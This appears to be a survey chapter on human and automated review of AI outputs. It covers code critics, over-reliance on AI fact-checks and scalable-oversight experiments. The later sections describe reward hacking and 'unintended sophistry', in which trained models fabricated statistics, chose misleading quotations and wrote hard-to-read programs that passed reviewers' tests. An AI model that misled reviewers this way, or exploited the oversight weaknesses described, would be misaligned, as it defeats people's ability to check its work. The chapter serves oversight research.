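Data from one company can't establish a general trend, and this company was unusually keen on AI and let developers spend as much on it as they wanted. The evidence from public projects is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues found that pull requests with signs of AI use received formal reviews less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor.

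Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. Among accepted pull requests by AI agents in public projects, the share with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. But they also show that the comparison depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who started the agent counts, and less if not.

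### How much an automated critic misses

At He and colleagues' company, about a third of the code now gets no human review, so its safety depends largely on what an AI critic catches. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how well critics catch bugs in solutions to short Python problems with hidden tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the solutions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Critics read each solution up to eight times, and Dong counted it as flagged if a critic reported a problem serious enough to block it in any of those readings.

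| Critic | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Three models, twenty readings in total | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting minor findings too | 59% | 34% |

A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught only 11 percent of the faulty programs. Repeated readings caught more, and the eighth still added about two percentage points, but they also flagged more correct programs. Pooling the three models caught many more faulty programs but also raised more false alarms. The pooled critics were stricter but apparently no better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. They scored 0.31 on d′, which measures that ability separately from strictness, compared with 0.47 for the eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra.

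The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same reviews. When only serious findings were counted, it was hardly more likely to flag a faulty program than a correct one. When minor findings were included, it flagged more of the faulty programs than any other critic in the table, because for many of them it had reported only minor findings. A team that reads only the comments marked as serious could therefore miss most of such a critic's useful findings.

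These rates would be too pessimistic for code in general, because Dong removed every program that failed the visible tests, leaving the subtler errors. The critics also couldn't run the code, unlike OpenAI's. But the study shows that the same critic can look cautious or aggressive depending on how the user counts its findings. The wording of the task also matters. When Dong changed the instructions for scientific programs to ask about one step of a larger problem instead of the whole, the share of correct programs the critic flagged fell from 69 percent to 36 percent, and the share of faulty ones fell from 88 percent to 73 percent.

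Simple mechanical checks and AI critics miss different things. Dong tested both on reports of scientific results. A program that compared each number in a report with its source flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own data, but none of the 25 whose sources contained the same false result. The AI critic flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be sound, but Dong found that 8 of these objections were correct because the study's own materials contained mistakes.

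More capable critics may be unable to find some of the remaining bugs, because the task instructions do not specify what the program should do. Three kinds of model all failed to flag the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that the instructions for 44 of these did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. Dong did this analysis after seeing the results, and no person checked the ratings, so the proportion is uncertain.

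*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found something similar on a very small scale, using five functions that each contained one planted bug. AI critics' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In one experiment, the critic reviewed it five times, each time raising a different concern about sorting and declaring the function correct. The code was internally consistent, so neither the critic nor a human reviewer could recognize the bug without knowing which method the user wanted, though a human could ask.

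## Checking facts and answers with AI help without simply deferring to it

A critique gives a reviewer a possible flaw to confirm or reject. When the task is to check whether a statement is true, an AI can do much more of the work by searching the web, quoting sources, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. A team that sets up such a check has to decide how much of this to show the reviewer, and find out whether the reviewer's decisions are better than the AI's verdicts.

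Suppose the AI is right on a share p of the items. Reviewers who have its help are right on a share x of those items, and on a share y of the items that the AI gets wrong. Then

reviewers' accuracy = p·x + (1 − p)·y

and they are more accurate than the AI alone when

(1 − p)·y > p·(1 − x)

The left side is the share of items on which reviewers correct the AI's errors, and the right side is the share on which they reject its correct verdicts. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, reviewers who correct half of its errors still lower overall accuracy when they reject more than about 6 percent of its correct verdicts.

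Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong verdict when the reviewer could have caught the error. It lowers y, so the most useful experiments report accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong.

### Explanations that convince people when they are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check against Wikipedia, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one kind of help. One group saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search system. Another saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had written from the same passages.

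| Participants saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People who read the explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Common reasons for their decisions were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, and that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

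ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict. According to the formula, people with explanations corrected ChatGPT on about 8 claims in 100 and rejected its correct verdict on about 10.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies for over-reliance: showing explanations of why the claim was true and why it was false side by side, and showing the passages together with the explanation. Both reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did. A weakness of the two-sided version is that ChatGPT had to argue for the wrong answer every time. For example, it argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by stating that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim. That mistake is easy to spot, but a reader may not be able to tell a subtler bad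 argument from a good one.

Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. A larger experiment at Google DeepMind has since found much the same pattern and examined which parts of an AI's output cause the problem.

### Sending the doubtful items to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

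The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives an overall verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

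The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Crowdworkers, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the crowdworkers' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent.

Confidence-based routing takes advantage of this difference. The system accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other items to people. The gain over the AI alone is

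gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy, on those items)

Here people received 14.6 percent of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI, so overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. This is a case of complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. But Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

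### Quotations without a verdict

The next experiment tested whether AI help could make people more accurate on the doubtful sentences. This was a hard test because people were already better than the AI on those sentences. Each of the ten groups had about 70 crowdworkers. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

| What people saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
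|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results | 69% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| All of that, with reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 65% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results and quotations together produced a statistically significant improvement overall. They helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The full output helped more when the AI was right, but it did so much harm when the AI was wrong that the overall gain was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers had warned participants in several places that the AI's output could be misleading.

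The quotations may have helped because the AI had often found a relevant source even when it misjudged what the source showed. People who see the quotation without the AI's conclusion have to work out what it implies. Participants given only the search results, which contained the same sources among many others, took the longest and did no better than people without help.

People who saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score but no explanation also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. The AI's confidence was low on all of these sentences, so the score should have made people more careful. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy. The drop just missed statistical significance, but that doesn't mean showing only a verdict is safe.

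A team might still want to show verdicts when its AI is more reliable than this one was on the doubtful sentences. By a rough calculation, if the rates in the table held for other items, a reviewer would do better with the full output than with the quotations once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. But above about 76 percent, the AI alone would be more accurate than a reviewer with the full output. So showing one reviewer the verdict would be the most accurate option only between those two figures. The team should show quotations if its AI is less accurate than that, and accept the AI's verdict or use better reviewers if it is more accurate. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the rates would surely be different on easier sentences. However, Jain and colleagues also found that routing never worked best with a confidence threshold above 0.75.

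### Help that stops helping

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5 percent of the doubtful sentences. Routing those sentences to the majority vote raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, which they present as a gain of two points over routing to people without help.

But the comparison is unfair because the votes without help came from the first round of the study, whereas many people who saw the quotations had taken part before and practised the task. In a third round, everyone came from the more experienced pool. Crowdworkers without help were right on 74.1 percent of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3 percent in the second round, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. With majority votes, routing reached 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with quotations. People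 who saw the full output with the AI's confidence were right on 70.0 percent of the doubtful sentences, significantly less often than people without help.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a result from new reviewers may not hold for experienced ones. A team could check this by having a small, randomly chosen group of its reviewers work without help every few months.

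The routing kept working in every round. It seems to improve accuracy more reliably than any of the displays, at least when the AI's confidence is informative.

### People who chat with a model

A team could let reviewers question the AI instead of designing a display. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for this. They looked for tasks on which experts succeed but ordinary people and current models do not. In one task, participants answered specialised multiple-choice exam questions without web access. In the other, they had five minutes to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words, too little time to read all of it.

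| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of the people chatting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model were clearly more accurate than either people or the model alone, even though the model was an unreliable chatbot and nobody had designed a special procedure. Participants described sensible tactics, such as asking for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. They learned not to trust its arithmetic.

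The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, then left out one who had done far better than the others without help. Leaving that person out fits the experiment's purpose, which was to study people who know less than the model, but it means the results don't apply to the strongest reviewers. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which reviewers normally can't do, although participants' accuracy barely improved as they went along.

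They also became overconfident. The group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the exam questions, but 19 percent of those answers were wrong.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations from this experiment and suggest that part of the gain may have come from people answering the exam questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. People would then score higher than either they or the model would alone, without detecting any errors in the model's answers.

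On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, though one might expect the reverse if careful questioning had produced the gain. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They also did worse on questions where they restarted the conversation. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. On the stories, conversation length made no difference.

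This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. Questioning the model could have improved accuracy on those questions while still leaving it lower than on easy ones. So people may have simply deferred to the model, but the conversations can't establish that they did.

A rough calculation gives the explanation more support. The exam questions had four options, so people who scored 57 percent alone probably knew about 43 percent of the answers and guessed the others. Suppose they had answered the questions they knew and taken the model's answer to the rest, with the model right 57 percent of the time. They would have scored

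0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what they did score. The same calculation for the stories gives 72 percent, somewhat below the actual 77 percent. Here people may have done something more than defer, such as using the model to find the relevant part of the story. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the questions they can't answer are no harder than average for the model. The close match on the exam questions is therefore partly luck, but it shows that simple deference could account for the whole gain.

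This matters because the benefit of such a strategy shrinks toward zero as models improve. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, the strategy beats the model by k(1 − m). With k at 43 percent, the gain is about 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57 percent of the time, but only about 2 points for one that is right 95 percent of the time. People who can find errors in answers they couldn't have produced themselves would remain useful for longer.

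### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer from memory. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, describes both experiments in full.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer. The researchers arranged the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting.

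| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First guesses, all participants | 55% |
| After chatting, without the two arguments | 69% |
| After chatting, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model's direct answers | 75% |

Chatting with the model helped people a great deal, but they would have been more accurate if they had just taken its direct answer. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. We calculate from the overall accuracy that they ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 it got right.

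Even the 72 successes don't all reflect good checking. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the conversation, so people could succeed by agreeing with it. In another 12, the participant had found nothing useful, already knew the answer, had broken the rules or seemed to have picked the right answer by mistake. In the remaining 40, people noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or used those responses to work out the answer. So people caught about one in five of the model's errors by questioning it. That's useful, but the method depends on contradictions in the model's responses, which may be less common with better models.

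Reading the two arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but on questions the model got wrong, people who had read both were clearly more accurate than people who had not. The arguments also made people less inclined to follow the model in general. After chatting, people who had read them multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not.

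The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm the result. If it holds up, showing both arguments would make sense when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than missing a right one. However, people who read both arguments gave slightly less accurate probabilities, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

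### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The typical time per question in the first experiment, seven minutes, may have been too short, and participants had no outside source to check the model against. The second experiment addressed both problems. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They asked the freelancers not to use AI for this research.

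The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. They gave a final estimate after their research. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Freelancers with guidance were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, which is not a significant difference. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse. This difference disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

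The guidance was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged only 39 percent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. One published example asks which of two Lojban sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differ in a single word, and GPT-4's first two suggestions, to look up each version of that word, were sensible. But it also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which is the same in both sentences. Confirming that phrase can't favour either answer, but it may make GPT-4's reasoning look more trustworthy.

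More worryingly, the freelancers on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One who had been misled found nothing that disputed the answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes.

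The freelancers probably gave too much weight to findings that agreed with GPT-4, because they became more confident in its wrong answers on average. Someone who searches for a contradiction and doesn't find one does have some reason to become more confident. Suppose that a search exposes 30 percent of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A reviewer who was 75 percent confident in an answer should then be about 81 percent confident after finding no contradiction. But a search that exposes an error should reduce confidence drastically, and on the log-odds scale the researchers used, these drops should outweigh the small increases. People who weighed their findings correctly would therefore become less confident in wrong answers on average, or at worst stay the same. The freelancers may also have given GPT-4's answer too little weight at first and made up for this later, and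 the data can't rule this out.

The research gave people some useful information, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they didn't learn enough to do better than GPT-4 alone.

A third group of ten people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73 percent of the time, as often as the other participants, but their individual scores varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50 and 58 percent. The group was very small, and its members were not randomly assigned. Still, the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's answer first brings reviewers' accuracy closer to the AI's, raising the scores of the weakest reviewers and lowering those of the best.

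Paying people for accuracy does not easily prevent overreliance on AI. The freelancers with the bonus still grew more confident in wrong answers. Jain and colleagues offered some of their crowdworkers a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

### A newer model and more kinds of task

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether the DeepMind results extend beyond fact-checking in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Jain led this project too. The tasks included difficult science questions, long documents, factual questions and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini.

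On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority vote of people without help was right 49.9 percent of the time. Routing questions between the two by the AI's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Perfect routing would have gained 8.9 points, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

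That is unfortunate, because people had the most to offer on deception. On one set of conversations, they were slightly more accurate than the AI and often caught different things, with people noticing attempts at manipulation and the AI detecting technical threats. A team that has measured where its reviewers do well could instead route work by type of task.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent, a difference of less than one question.

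| | Share of the 122 questions | Gain from seeing the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 38% | 17.4 points |
| AI wrong | 62% | 5.3 points (not significant) |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right, after weighting each case by how common it was. People improved mostly by adopting its correct answers and rarely by correcting its mistakes. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Recchia and colleagues found the same weakness, but here it appeared with a newer model and on questions where the AI was usually wrong.

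In another condition, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which it was least confident. This helped with long documents and factual questions, which divide naturally into parts. But on the deception tasks, the final answers were wrong every time. The AI had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its questions covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People answered only the questions assigned to them, so they could not correct the omission.

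The participants were not experts, and Xu and colleagues note that results could be very different for people who know the subject. GPT-5-mini may also have seen some of the questions in training, since they came from public datasets.

### When people and AI do better together

These results fit a wider pattern that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39). Because that comparison is with the better of the two, people in many of these experiments may still have done better with the AI than without it, as they did in Si and colleagues' study.

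There were exceptions to the average loss. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the analysis, combinations lost accuracy on tasks that involved making a decision but gained on tasks that involved creating something. They also note that the average loss was not evident in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The AI or the designs may have improved, or there may have been too few studies to detect a loss.

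Reviewing is a decision task, and the AI is increasingly better at it than the person, so a human-AI team should be expected by default to be less accurate than the AI alone. The DeepMind study avoided this loss by giving people only the items on which they were more accurate than the AI. CriticGPT's reviewers helped by deleting false claims from its critiques.

The team could also keep the AI's verdict hidden until the reviewer has finished checking, as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which over-reliance fell when people had to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice. The reviewer would probably need to do the research before making that decision, because participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments made a quick guess first and still deferred.

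The team can then treat disagreement as a warning. If a reviewer working alone is right 73 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they would agree on about 62 percent of the questions and be right on 89 percent of those. An expert could decide the rest. In practice, agreement would be less reliable than this, because many questions that are hard for the AI are hard for people too, so their errors overlap. If the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, agreement is even weaker evidence that the answer is right.

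## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead reviewers

When a reviewer accepts a wrong answer and a developer trains a model on that verdict, the model may learn which errors reviewers let through and make more of them. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for cases where ordinary training has the side effect of making a model more convincing when it is wrong. Their study, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, became the main evidence that this happens with real reviewers. A critique of the study's code has since cast doubt on whether the training was ordinary.

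### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- **True correctness (R\*)** is what developers actually want.
- **Human approval (R_human)** is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- **The training reward (R_train)** is a cheap automatic stand-in for human approval, usually a reward model.

Training directly raises only R_train, the reward model's score. Developers build the reward model from people's verdicts, so it inherits the weaknesses in those verdicts. If reviewers are impressed by statistics that they don't check, the reward model will also give higher scores to answers with statistics. If adding statistics is easier than finding the right answer, the language model will then earn more reward without becoming more accurate. Researchers call this reward hacking.

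Reward hacking becomes sophistry only if the outputs that exploit the reward model also mislead people. They may not, because the model trains against the reward model, not the reviewers. For example, earlier researchers trained a summariser on an automatic score and got barely readable summaries, which people could recognise as bad and reject.

A simple formula (an illustration, not one from the paper) shows when to expect this. Suppose that

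R_train = b·C + s·P

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is how persuasive the answer sounds, and b and s are the weights on each. If b is large and the model is able to find correct answers, it can earn a lot by being right. If b is close to zero, or the model has no way to find the correct answer, it can only earn more by being more persuasive.

### Reviewers' verdicts before and after training

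Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered reading questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs to solve difficult exercises from the APPS dataset. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

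The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot, reviewers had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests of its problem. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

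Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but reviewers' verdicts did.

| Before → after training | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
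| Reviewers whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in false acceptance as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points; the relative increases were 59% and 62%. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong more than half the time.

Did the reviewers just become more lenient? If correctness stayed the same, the table contains enough to work this out. As shares of all outputs,

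change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

change in correct outputs accepted = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

On APPS, reviewers accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 outputs but almost no additional correct ones. On QuALITY, they accepted 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct one with the general reward model, and 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones with the task-specific one. So reviewers had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not simply more lenient.

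The reviewers also kept trying after the model was trained. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after its training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers had already dismissed 10 of the 45 people first hired for the reading questions, including some who blindly agreed with the model, and 10 of the 20 hired for the programs. Less carefully chosen reviewers would probably have done worse.

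The size of the effect is less certain. The false acceptance rates come from roughly 100 questions per setting that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one verdict on each, the true increase could plausibly be from 11 to 38 points on QuALITY (with the task-specific reward model) and from 5 to 32 on APPS. The APPS result also depends on just ten students, and its p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold.

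Reviewers' false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs they accept, can rise because the model has improved. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs are wrong, 40 of them obviously and 20 subtly, and that reviewers accept 10 percent of the obvious failures and 70 percent of the subtle ones. They accept 18 wrong programs, or 30 percent. If training corrects 30 of the obvious failures, reviewers accept 15 of the remaining 30 wrong programs, so the rate rises to 50 percent even though fewer wrong programs get through. If training instead makes 20 obvious failures subtle without correcting any, the rate also rises to 50 percent, but reviewers now accept 30 wrong programs. A team that sees this rate rise therefore needs to check whether the model has become more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment the model had not, and comparing the same questions before and after training also rules out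 the possibility that the rate rose only because training corrected obvious failures.

### How the wrong outputs convinced people

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more skilfully afterwards. On a question about open-access journals and redirecting funds, it first argued for the wrong answer in general terms. After training, it supported the same wrong answer with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A reviewer wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct.

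The trained model was also better at choosing real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one story, the ruling Belphins are robots, but both the trained and untrained models said they were an alien race. A reviewer saw that the untrained model's quotation didn't support that answer. The trained model quoted passages about where the Belphins came from, and its reviewer accepted the answer.

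Other arguments became more convincing because they stopped contradicting themselves. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted reviewers to a problem. After training, it defended its choice consistently, and its remaining reasoning errors were subtler. Reviewers who look for contradictions to detect errors, as many of Recchia and colleagues' participants did, would have found fewer contradictions after training.

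The trained model's programs typically passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one pair of incorrect programs, the trained model's passed 27 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58 percent, but only the untrained model's failed the reviewer's tests. The untrained model's program also had a separate, clearly named function in which the bug was easy to see, while the trained model's had no such functions and used deeply nested loops and conditions. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which the trained model's programs were likely to pass.

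This result follows quite directly from the reward. The researchers rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and reviewers then checked its programs with easy tests. The result is still a useful warning, because a developer who trains a coding model on a small set of tests, without any human ratings, does much the same thing.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenge the claim that ordinary training caused these results. Hoping to build on the experiment, they first repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model. The training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each of their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even the starting model published by Wen and colleagues chose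 B for 88.5 percent of questions, which they hadn't known.

When Chandna and colleagues read the code, they found two problems. Neither reward model received the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the story, a reward model can hardly reward the correct answer, but it can reward an argument that sounds good. In the formula above, b is close to zero.

The language model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered over 90 percent of the questions correctly from the full stories. So on most questions the model being trained could only guess, and training could improve its arguments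 but not its answers.

Wen and colleagues didn't explain either choice in the original paper. A table in their appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it. Readers therefore had little chance of noticing that the reward model received none of the passage.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, giving both models the complete story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the model explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and they changed the reward model's instructions. In a third run, they kept the new model and instructions but handled the story as they had in the first run.

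| Run | Story | Accuracy | Did the training reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Shortened, and withheld from the reward model | Fell slightly | Yes |
| Corrected setup | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| New model and instructions only | Shortened, and withheld from the reward model | Stayed near chance | No |

The corrected run is strong evidence that the original setup prevented the model from learning to be right. (Chandna and colleagues' appendix puts the rise at 36 to 70 percent instead. A score of 36 percent is worse than guessing, perhaps because the model at first often ran out of space before giving an answer. Either way, the improvement is large.)

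Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the two problems with the story, but it didn't return in the third run, when they put both problems back. The new model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop it. Their runs do show that the original result is fragile, a point they make elsewhere.

Whether a run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count a run only if accuracy falls, while Wen and colleagues require only that accuracy not improve as the reward rises. If the reward rose in the third run, that run may count as reward hacking under the second definition. Its arguments may also have become more persuasive, but only a test with human reviewers could show that.

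Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the training with the task-specific reward model or on the programs. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had an academic budget. They also didn't repeat any of the human studies, so we don't know whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. Even if they did, reviewers might not accept more wrong answers overall. In the original study, about half the untrained model's answers were wrong and reviewers accepted 47 percent of those, or about 23 wrong answers per 100. If 28 answers per 100 were wrong and reviewers accepted 70 percent of them, they would accept about 20.

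The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read. In the version of their critique posted in December 2025, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on programs.

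### The reply

That version of the critique also contains a reply by Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to study what happens under flawed supervision, and that they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since ordinary preference models are exploitable too.

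They defend both choices about the story as realistic. They withheld it from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They say that shortening it is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere, but they maintain that the deception was unintended.

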